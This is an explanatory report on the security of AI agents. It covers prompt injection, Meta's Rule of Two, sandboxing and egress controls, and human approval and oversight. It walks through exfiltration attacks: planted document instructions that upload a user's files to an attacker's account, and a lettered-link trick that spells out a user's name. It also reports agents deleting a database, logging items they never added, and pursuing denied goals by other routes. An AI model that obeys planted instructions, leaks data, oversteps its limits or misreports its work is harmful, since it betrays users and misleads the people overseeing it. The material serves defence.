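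Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves. Someone might add a mail connector one week and a web connector the next, and neither supplier would have made a mistake. Willison warns that suppliers can't protect users who mix tools. He isn't reassured by products that claim to detect 95% of attacks either, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. On this view, the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three elements.

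### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for designers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or placing an order, so the rule covers more kinds of damage than the trifecta. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

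Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details. The developer limits the assistant's ability to take actions or communicate externally by requiring the user to confirm every booking or payment, and by letting the assistant open only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has composed itself.

An agent's configuration can also change during a session. The agent might research printers on the open web with no access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens the user's files. The switch has to be one-way because the agent may have read a planted instruction during its web research.

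Starting a new session empties the agent's context window, the text the model can currently read. But a poisoned note saved in memory can carry over into the new session, so a developer applying the rule should count memory as a possible source of untrustworthy input.

Meta says the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes and can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is meant to supplement least privilege.

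### What the cartridge agent would lose

The cartridge agent has all three elements of the trifecta. It reads private mail, sees text from strangers, and communicates with a shop and with Mike.

If the developer removed the agent's access to private data, the user would have to type in the cartridge model and Mike's address. The agent could still compare shops, perhaps in the "logged out" mode that some developers offer, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as letting an agent act without the user's credentials. But a shop needs a name, a delivery address and a means of payment, so the user would have to complete the checkout.

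Removing untrusted content would let the agent do more of the errand. The agent could read mail only from senders the user trusts, which would exclude the planted email. It would also need a connector that returned only prices, stock levels and delivery dates, because the shop's web pages contain reviews. The agent could then reorder from the usual shop, but it couldn't look for a better price elsewhere or find a receipt from an unfamiliar seller. Some risk would remain because an attacker might take over a trusted sender's account.

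Without outside communication, the agent could find the receipt and draft the message to Mike, but the user would have to place the order and send the message. That removes much of the reason for delegating the errand. It is more practical to let the agent communicate only with Mike and the usual shop. It could then still complete the task, but a planted email could no longer make it forward receipts to a stranger.

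Willison thinks the outside connection is usually the easiest element to restrict without making a product much less useful. Suppliers seem to agree, since they have fixed most of the published attacks by closing the route the data took.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows how much users lose when a system thoroughly blocks the ways private data can leave. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that OpenAI launched for businesses in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the other features users lose, including agent mode, deep research, web images and shopping agents. A user in Lockdown Mode therefore couldn't delegate the cartridge errand.

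Planted instructions can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode and distort its answers. Data may also leak through apps that a company's administrator leaves enabled. Willison approves of the mode because ordinary software enforces its limits. But he points out that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

Anthropic has offered evidence that such sacrifices may no longer be as necessary. It commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code in auto mode, in which a model decides whether to approve the agent's actions. None of 720 injection attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models.

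This is a strong result, but zero successes in 720 attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, even if the attempts were independent. Attempts within the same scenario are probably not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package presented as a normal setup step. Limiting a coding agent to test data would reduce the harm even if that attack worked.

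### Checking an address before the agent opens it

A developer could try to prevent leaks through web addresses by letting the agent visit only well-known sites. OpenAI found two problems with this. Many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site may lead to the attacker's. A short list of allowed sites also causes frequent warnings about harmless sites, so people learn to click through the warnings.

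OpenAI's Safe Url check tests whether the exact address an agent wants to open is already in OpenAI's index of public web pages. OpenAI builds the index with a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in the index existed independently of the conversation and is much less likely to contain the user's data. The agent can open such an address automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

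Suppose a planted review tells the cartridge agent to open a URL that ends with the user's home address. The crawler almost certainly wouldn't have recorded that exact URL, so the agent couldn't open it silently. The shop's public product page would pass the check, but a private order-tracking page might trigger a warning because its URL is unique to the order.

According to OpenAI, the system can also show the user the information that would be sent, or block the transfer. The check applies to page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the web address and doesn't claim that the page is trustworthy.

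A similar check in Claude had a loophole, which Willison described in July 2026. Claude's web-fetching tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, who discovered the flaw, built a site with a separate link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The order of the visits revealed the name, although none of the addresses contained private data. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the loophole by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

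The same trick might work against a public index if an attacker published the lettered pages and the crawler recorded them before the attack. Developers therefore need to check each address and also consider what a series of visits reveals.

### Cleaning what the app displays

Checking the agent's own browsing doesn't stop an app from fetching an image when it displays the agent's answer. Díaz and colleagues say the part of the software that displays the answer should treat it as untrusted, neutralise any code in it, and check links and embedded content before loading them.

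An app can load images only from a list of approved sites, but someone has to maintain the list. Salesforce's agent product still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and showed that customer data could reach their server. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from generating links to untrusted sites.

The Copilot Cowork case shows that the agent's text has to be cleaned everywhere it might appear. An app could remove external images from its own chat window and still leak data when the user's email program displays a message the agent wrote.

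### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A stolen password can do more damage than a stolen receipt because it can give access to a whole mailbox rather than reveal one purchase. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to keep longer-lived credentials outside the agent's context window, so the model never reads them.

The cartridge agent can search the mail without holding the mail password. It asks the connector to search for "cartridge", and software outside the agent's environment adds the credential and returns only the results.

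The agent could still misuse the connector. If the mail tool allows forwarding, a hijacked agent can forward the receipts without seeing a password. Keeping credentials out of reach prevents an attacker from using them elsewhere or after the task ends, but the developer also has to limit what the connector can do.

### Anthropic's three designs

Sandboxes and egress controls work best together. A sandbox with an open internet connection can leak everything inside it, and egress controls are of little use if the agent can alter the software that enforces them.

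Anthropic built three different arrangements for its products. The table shows each one's original or standard design, leaving aside any connectors the user adds.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files |
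| Claude Code | A sandbox on the developer's computer | Can read files but write only in the workspace, with no network access by default | The user has to understand commands to judge exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user chooses, Claude's settings folder and listed sites | A full virtual machine has to start, and security software can't see inside |

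The Claude.ai container is isolated and disappears after the session. An attacker could steal little from the user there, so Anthropic focused on protecting its own servers and keeping customers' sessions separate.

Claude Code needs access to a programmer's real files, so its sandbox lets the agent read them but blocks the network unless the user allows a connection. The sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. A process outside the sandbox can still run a command without these limits, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval may let private data out.

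Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users, who are mostly not programmers, to make such decisions. It first put the whole agent in a virtual machine, with nothing outside that could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. It judged that this had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still limited the code's access to files and the network.

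The limits on files can also fail when a link inside the permitted folder points to a file elsewhere on the computer. The software therefore has to follow the link to its destination before checking whether access is allowed.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on its personal plans to the cloud and removed the option to run them only on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each cloud session gets its own temporary sandbox, and the only credentials in it expire within hours. All traffic leaving the sandbox passes through a proxy, a program that checks and relays it. The sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass the proxy. The agent can reach files on the user's computer only through the desktop app and only in folders the user has connected.

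The cloud design protects the user's computer better, but any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. Companies can still run Cowork locally. Anthropic also warns them that their network rules for Cowork don't apply to web search, web fetching or connectors. An administrator who turned off network access might think no data can leave, even though a mail connector could still send it out.

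### Gemini Spark

Google described a similar design for the business version of Gemini Spark. In *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, Kurian (2026) wrote that every task runs in a new, isolated virtual machine, so that data never overlaps between sessions. All traffic goes through a gateway that enforces data loss prevention, which checks for sensitive information before it leaves a company. The agent never handles the user's credentials directly, and it needs explicit approval for high-risk actions such as sending email.

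A new virtual machine for each task would stop an attack in one session from reading files left by another. It wouldn't stop a leak within a single task that had access to both the mailbox and an outgoing connection, so preventing that leak depends on the gateway and the approval step. Kurian doesn't explain how the gateway recognises sensitive data. A card number has a predictable format, but a confidential plan written in ordinary sentences is harder to detect.

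Willison (2026) looked for Google's account of how Spark would handle prompt injection and found nothing more informative than this description. Because people would give Spark so much sensitive data, Willison thought it could become the first major agent security disaster unless its protections were extremely strong.

### The leak through an approved domain

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal files from it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* states that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude.ai, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

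Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to most of the internet, but it had to allow traffic to Anthropic's API for the product to work. That API also lets customers upload files to their accounts. In one demonstration, a document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Cowork never prompted the user for approval.

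The egress control worked as designed. It checked that the data was going to Anthropic, which was on the approved list, but not whose account would receive it. A company that allowed its staff to send money only to one bank would have the same problem, because a thief can open an account there too.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects a request made with an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests.

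Anthropic concluded that allowing an agent to access a domain lets it use every function available there. Google's coding tool Antigravity had the same weakness in November 2025. Its browser could visit only listed sites, but the default list included one where anyone could create a page that recorded incoming requests. PromptArmor used that site to show how an attacker could collect stolen credentials.

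In the cartridge errand, permission to use the shop's site could also let the agent post reviews, message sellers or log in to a different account. The developer should restrict the agent to searching and ordering from the user's own account, which is harder than listing an allowed domain. Chrome's limits on sites have a similar gap when the attack and the private data are on the same site.

Anthropic also noted that the established isolation software had worked, while its custom proxy had failed. The fix is another custom proxy, so it needs the same scrutiny.

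### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies run endpoint detection software on their staff's computers to look for signs of an intrusion. Security teams that evaluated Cowork found that this software couldn't monitor the agent inside its virtual machine, because the barrier isolating the agent from the rest of the computer also blocked the software.

Anthropic first offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, but acknowledged that this wasn't the same as live monitoring. By November 2026, it was testing a way for companies to run their own security sensor inside the local virtual machine, though this doesn't cover cloud sessions.

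Companies can also receive a live stream of Cowork's activity from local and cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says current versions leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls by default. A company that includes this content can investigate a suspected leak more easily, but its logs may then hold the same private data it is trying to protect.

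## Confirmation requests, activity records and user trust

An agent with narrow access can still do harm within its task, for example by ordering the wrong cartridges. Developers often leave the last check to the user, who can approve an action beforehand, watch it happen or read about it afterwards. These checks work only if the user notices when something is wrong, and several studies from 2026 found that people often don't.

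### When Chrome and Android stop to ask

Chrome's agent asks for confirmation in three situations, according to Parker. One is before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those handling banking or medical information. Ordinary software checks each site against a fixed list, so a planted instruction can't prevent the request.

The agent also asks the user to confirm before Chrome signs in to a site with a password from Google Password Manager. The model can't read the stored passwords, so it depends on the browser to sign in, and the browser can request confirmation every time.

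The agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another action with serious consequences, then ask for permission or have the user complete the step. No list could cover every button that buys something, so this relies on a model to recognise what a click will do. Parker says Google is still improving the model's accuracy in unclear cases. In the cartridge errand, the request before paying is therefore less dependable than the one before signing in to the shop, even though paying is riskier.

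Android also alerts users before sensitive tasks such as purchases. In a planned feature called Android Halo, an agent's questions will appear in a small area at the top of the screen. Users will be able to grant permission with one tap without leaving the app they are using, according to Android Authority's *Why I’m excited (and a little uneasy) about Android Halo’s always-on AI* (2026). This is convenient, but people will have to decide while they are thinking about something else.

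### What users can watch and stop

Chrome lists each step in a work log as the agent takes it, and the user can pause or stop the task, or take over. The agent's tab glows and carries a badge, and an indicator in the corner of the window shows that the agent is active, as 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) reported. On Android, users can follow a task in a "live view" and switch to manual control, according to McCullough's *The Intelligent OS* (2026). If they move to another app, a notification they can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

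The notification shows users that the agent is running, but they have to open the live view to see what it is doing. Even then, they may not be able to stop a mistake in time, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds.

Google has promised a 24-hour history in Android's Privacy Dashboard, which could show that an agent opened a shopping app overnight. Google's description doesn't mention individual actions, so the user might have to check the shop's records to learn what the agent bought. If the wrong item arrived three days later, the history would no longer show that the agent had opened the app.

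Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. Besides watching and reviewing the agents' work, the developers oversaw them by setting limits in advance and working out a plan with the agent before it started.

### What to record

A log is useful only if it is accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants supervised Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a browser, as it added a pizza to a restaurant's online cart. In one session the agent logged that it had added three items. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

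The log should record what the tools did rather than rely on the agent's account of it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a recorder that does this by capturing each tool call, its details and its effects. It also tracks which files the agent used to make other files, so a reviewer can see when a harmless-looking report contains confidential data.

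The developer should keep the wording of any confirmation request and the user's answer, in addition to the inputs, tool calls and outputs that Google recommends logging. Without that record, nobody could later tell whether the user had approved sixteen cartridges or had seen a screen that showed "4".

Users can also leak private data by sharing such records. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* says that when someone shares a chat in which Gemini Agent used its browser, the public link includes screenshots of what the agent did. A user who wanted to show friends how the agent found cheap cartridges could publish a home address from the checkout page. Google tells users to review the link before sharing it.

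A safer default would leave screenshots out unless the user adds them. Developers can also hide card numbers and delete screenshots and message text sooner than basic facts such as the time, amount and recipient. But deleting details early makes a later investigation harder, especially if a planted instruction caused the harm and the log shows only an authorised tool call.

### What a 93% approval rate means

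Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that occurs when people receive many approval requests.

We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether users are paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve those 97 and reject the other three. A user who rejected three at random would have the same approval rate but provide almost no protection. To tell these users apart, we need to know whether they reject the dangerous requests.

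In interviews reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. But their recollections can't show how many dangerous requests they approved.

Planting a dangerous command in a permission request can show whether users check what they approve. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

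The decline is good evidence of fatigue. But most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh, which suggests another problem. They may not have read the command, or may not have understood what it would do. The result may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

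Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically.

Even attentive users can't properly judge a request that omits important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

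One remedy is to ask less often. The 84% reduction from Claude Code's sandbox would take a programmer from 200 requests a day to 32. That is below the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers did worst, and a larger share of the remaining requests should deserve attention.

Experienced users reduce confirmation requests by approving actions automatically about twice as often as new users, who do so in about 20% of sessions according to The Decoder. They also interrupt the agent more often while it works, although The Decoder considers the increase small. Supervising this way can be efficient for a programmer who can recognise a mistake and stop it in time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it becomes harder as agents write more complex commands or work in groups.

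### Do people notice when an agent goes wrong?

Coding requests are unusually technical, so people might do better with everyday tasks. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people and nine simulated scenarios. Each participant completed three tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, the participant had to choose the best job candidate, but a hidden note in a CV had biased the agent's recommendation.

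Participants who had seen a static security notice noticed something unusual in only 8.6% of cases, compared with 20% for a persistent warning and 25% for one that interrupted the task. Only 60 people saw each of the two stronger warnings, so the small difference between them could easily be chance. Technical experts did no better than other participants. Before the tasks, 75% of all participants had felt confident that they could spot problems with AI.

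Confidence was an equally poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at four or five out of five.

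A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect half the time when it came immediately after a task whose tests had failed, but in only one of 11 cases when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that people get little practice at catching occasional errors when an agent usually works.

People also approve actions that go beyond their request even when they can see what the agent is about to do. In Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request.

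People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went too far. In a second group, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the user, including all seven of these. That group blocked 53.9%. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40%, mainly because 81% of their rules were "ask" and they then approved most of the actions that went too far. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, so its result is less certain than the others. All three groups reported feeling in control.

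Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and may have welcomed the help. More worryingly, about a third of those who reviewed every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. They saw a plain description of the action, so unclear wording can't fully explain why they approved it.

### How explanations and plans affect trust

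More trust from users doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones, so trust should match reliability. Users who approve everything get the agent's mistakes along with its benefits, and rejecting everything avoids the mistakes only by giving up the benefits.

Hossain and colleagues measured both kinds of decision. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, six of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private.

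| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.6 points | 33.2 seconds |

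A larger difference means people were better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Stating the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") seemed to help further and took less time than the log. But with only 20 people per version, the last drop in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

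Explanations can also increase confidence without improving judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. In the second, participants checked an AI agent's finished answers using different summaries. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

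The third study tested an improved display that linked each requirement to the evidence for it. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display). When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed, because a tick appeared whenever the agent assessed a requirement as met, even if the assessment was wrong.

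The evidence on previewing plans is mixed. Claude's users often reject plans, which suggests that they engage with the plans, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. A plan also can't include decisions that arise later. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, an agent asked to compare ticket prices at an aquarium often guessed the child's price when it couldn't find one. Only half of the affected participants noticed.

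In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people could observe, approve or veto an agent's actions on websites designed to manipulate visitors. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of this research, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### Letting a model approve actions

If people are poor at reviewing routine requests, a model could review them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system. Some harmless actions, such as reading a file, need no approval. For riskier actions, a separate model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs on the side of blocking. If the model flags an action, it reviews that action again with more careful reasoning.

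The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. The agent therefore can't justify a bad action to the reviewer, and instructions planted in tool results can't reach the reviewer directly. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user for input.

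In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It caught about 83% of overeager actions, but that figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up" a set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

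The system did better on the clearly dangerous commands in the study of paid testers, blocking 89% of them. Human review would have added little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the model missed. But the system is less reliable when permission is unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests in which the system missed most of the risky actions.

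Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced it would do the same in most Claude apps. This is a sensible default for people who would otherwise approve every request. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves, and says auto mode does not replace careful human review of critical systems.

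Users also need to understand and control the automated reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control these guardrails.

### What Google promises and what it warns

Google's advertising for Chrome's agent conflicts with its safety advice for Gemini Agent, a related product. In *Help right where you need it*, Google advertises Chrome's agent with the line "Sit back and put Gemini on auto browse". On the help page for Gemini Agent, Google tells users that their active supervision is "the most important way to protect against risk". It adds that the agent's safeguards don't guarantee protection and aren't intended to replace supervision.

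Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent may buy something without permission or add the wrong quantity to the cart. An earlier version of the page also warned that the agent might say a task was done when it wasn't. A user who relied on the agent's final message would have no reason to check.

When Google launched Gemini Spark, which it has since renamed Tasks, it said the agent would never spend money or send email without checking first, according to GB News' *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*. But Android Authority reported on a leaked introductory screen with a warning that Spark might make purchases or share sensitive information without asking in some situations.

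Google also promoted Spark's ability to work while the user's phone and laptop were switched off. Its *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warned that users might then be unable to stop an unintended action, and advised against scheduling sensitive tasks.

These warnings help a careful reader decide what to delegate, but they can't make supervision reliable, because people often miss errors even when they are watching. The warnings may also make it easier to blame the user when something goes wrong.

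A confirmation request can protect users or shift blame to them, depending on what it lets them judge. If a checkout screen clearly shows an order for sixteen cartridges and the user approves it, the user has had a fair chance to object. If the screen shows only "Continue with order?", the approval gives the developer a record of consent but does little to protect the user. Gemini Agent's "Confirm all" button has a similar weakness, because one click can approve a list of tasks that the user hasn't read.

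Developers can test confirmation requests by planting errors in a simulated version of their product and measuring how many users catch them. If most users approve a shopping basket with the wrong items, for example, developers should change the screen or add another safeguard instead of telling users to be more careful.

### When to ask

Every unnecessary confirmation request makes the next one less effective, so an agent should ask rarely. It can take harmless steps, such as searching for a receipt, without asking. If an action is easy to reverse, an undo button is usually better than a request. If the user would never want an action, software should block it. The agent should save its requests for actions that are hard or impossible to undo and that depend on information that only the user has.

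The cartridge errand may need only one request, just before payment. It could read: "Pay $212 for 16 cartridges (four packs of four). You asked for four cartridges. The shop does not accept returns." The user can spot the mistake without understanding the agent's commands. The agent could send the message to Mike after a short delay, asking for confirmation only if the message included something more sensitive than the delivery date.

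The confirmation screen should show the quantity and price from the shop's basket, and any later change to the basket should cancel the approval. The screen should also let the user correct the order, since some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted an option other than accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal.

A refusal has to apply to the outcome, not just to one command. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are built to look for another route after a denial, which users can experience as a serious breach of trust. If the user rejects the order because sixteen cartridges are too many, the agent may propose a smaller order, but it shouldn't buy the same sixteen from another shop. If the user doesn't answer, the agent shouldn't place the order.

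## Who is responsible for which safeguard

Users often miss an agent's errors, so other parties have to provide most of the safeguards. Several companies usually share that work, and each may control only one part of the agent.

### Five parties

In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, outside parties such as shops, and users. Model developers should anticipate how others will use their models, assess the general risks, and keep improving defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers, the companies that offer agents to users, can run the agent in a sandbox, restrict its access, check its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and keep audit logs. Users decide what the agent is for and what it may access.

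The Forum is much vaguer about the other two parties. It defines tool and harness providers but gives them no specific duties. It says only that shops and other websites may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. This is often difficult because common login standards are designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party, so the shop sees only a valid login.

One company can fill several of these roles. For example, Google makes both the Gemini model and the agent in Chrome, but a start-up that builds a shopping agent with Google's Computer Use tool is only the deployer.

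### Dividing up the cartridge errand

The table assigns each main safeguard in the cartridge errand to the party best able to provide it. The last column gives an assumption that could leave a gap in protection.

| Party | Safeguards it can provide | What it may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Train the model to ignore the planted warranty email and to ask which Mike the user means | The product will block any harmful action the model still attempts |
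| Product builder | Cap spending, show the shop's basket before payment, limit who can receive messages, keep a log | The model will recognise every attack |
| Tool supplier | Offer a mail search that can't forward messages, and state quantities in single cartridges | The product will check whatever the tool returns |
| Shop | Label customer reviews as untrusted, and refuse orders outside the user's signed limits | Any order from a logged-in account is what the customer wanted |
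| User | Connect only the accounts the errand needs, check the basket, revoke access afterwards | The default settings are safe |

Suppose the shop's connector has a field called "quantity" that counts packs of four cartridges. The supplier explains this in its documentation and expects product builders to read it. The product builder expects the model to work out what the field means. The model maker expects the product to show the user the order before payment. The product does, but the screen repeats the agent's figure of "4", so the user approves the order and receives sixteen cartridges.

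The tool supplier could close this gap most easily by returning the number of single cartridges and the total price, which the product could then display. If the supplier doesn't, the product builder can take those figures from the shop's checkout or refuse to offer the connector. The builder is well placed to do this because it usually chooses the model and the tools and designs the screen the user sees, though it has less control over connectors that users add themselves.

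Safeguards at three parties failed to prevent the PocketOS deletion. The company's token allowed too much access, its hosting provider's API deleted data without a delay, and the coding tool's written rules didn't stop the agent.

### Anthropic's five principles and Google's three

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) sets out five principles: keep humans in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with human values and expectations, protect privacy across long interactions, and secure its dealings with other systems. Google's three principles are that agents should have human controllers, limited powers and observable actions.

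The companies agree most closely on human control. Both want a person to approve actions with serious consequences. In Anthropic's example, an agent that finds a company is overspending on software should get approval before it cancels any subscriptions.

Google and Anthropic also agree that people should be able to see what an agent is doing. Google asks for detailed logs and labels that automated checks can use, while Anthropic focuses more on explaining the agent's reasoning to the user during the task. For example, if a user asks an agent to reduce customer losses and it contacts the facilities team about office layouts, the user needs to know that it has linked the losses to sales staff in a noisy room, so they can check whether the link is real. Anthropic says it is still looking for the right level of detail, since too much would overwhelm people.

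Google relies on its three principles to control the risk that an agent departs from the user's intentions, and has no separate principle about human values. Anthropic also wants the agent to recognise what the user would object to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "organize my files" probably doesn't want it to delete apparent duplicates and rebuild every folder.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that it trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. On complex tasks, Claude checks in with users about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments. Anthropic finds value alignment hard to measure and says control and transparency are particularly important until it has reliable measures.

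The companies also treat privacy differently. Google's 2025 framework lists the disclosure of sensitive data as a main risk, and its 2026 principles for Android include data protection. Anthropic's privacy principle covers leaks that can happen without an attacker, such as when an agent learns something confidential while working for one department and mentions it while helping another. In the cartridge errand, the agent might read about the office closing down in an email Mike never received, then tell him that the delivery will arrive before the closure.

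Anthropic limits agents' powers in practice, but presents these limits as part of human control and privacy rather than as a separate principle. For example, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions, and users can give a connector one-time access to information.

A business that builds a product on someone else's model can limit the agent's powers and test those limits, but it can't retrain the model's values and has to rely on the model maker for that. Anthropic therefore asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. It also wants standards bodies to maintain shared tests of how well agents resist prompt injection and how reliably they reveal uncertainty, because companies currently use their own methods.

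### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* For example, the Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to agents and may require safeguards in their design.

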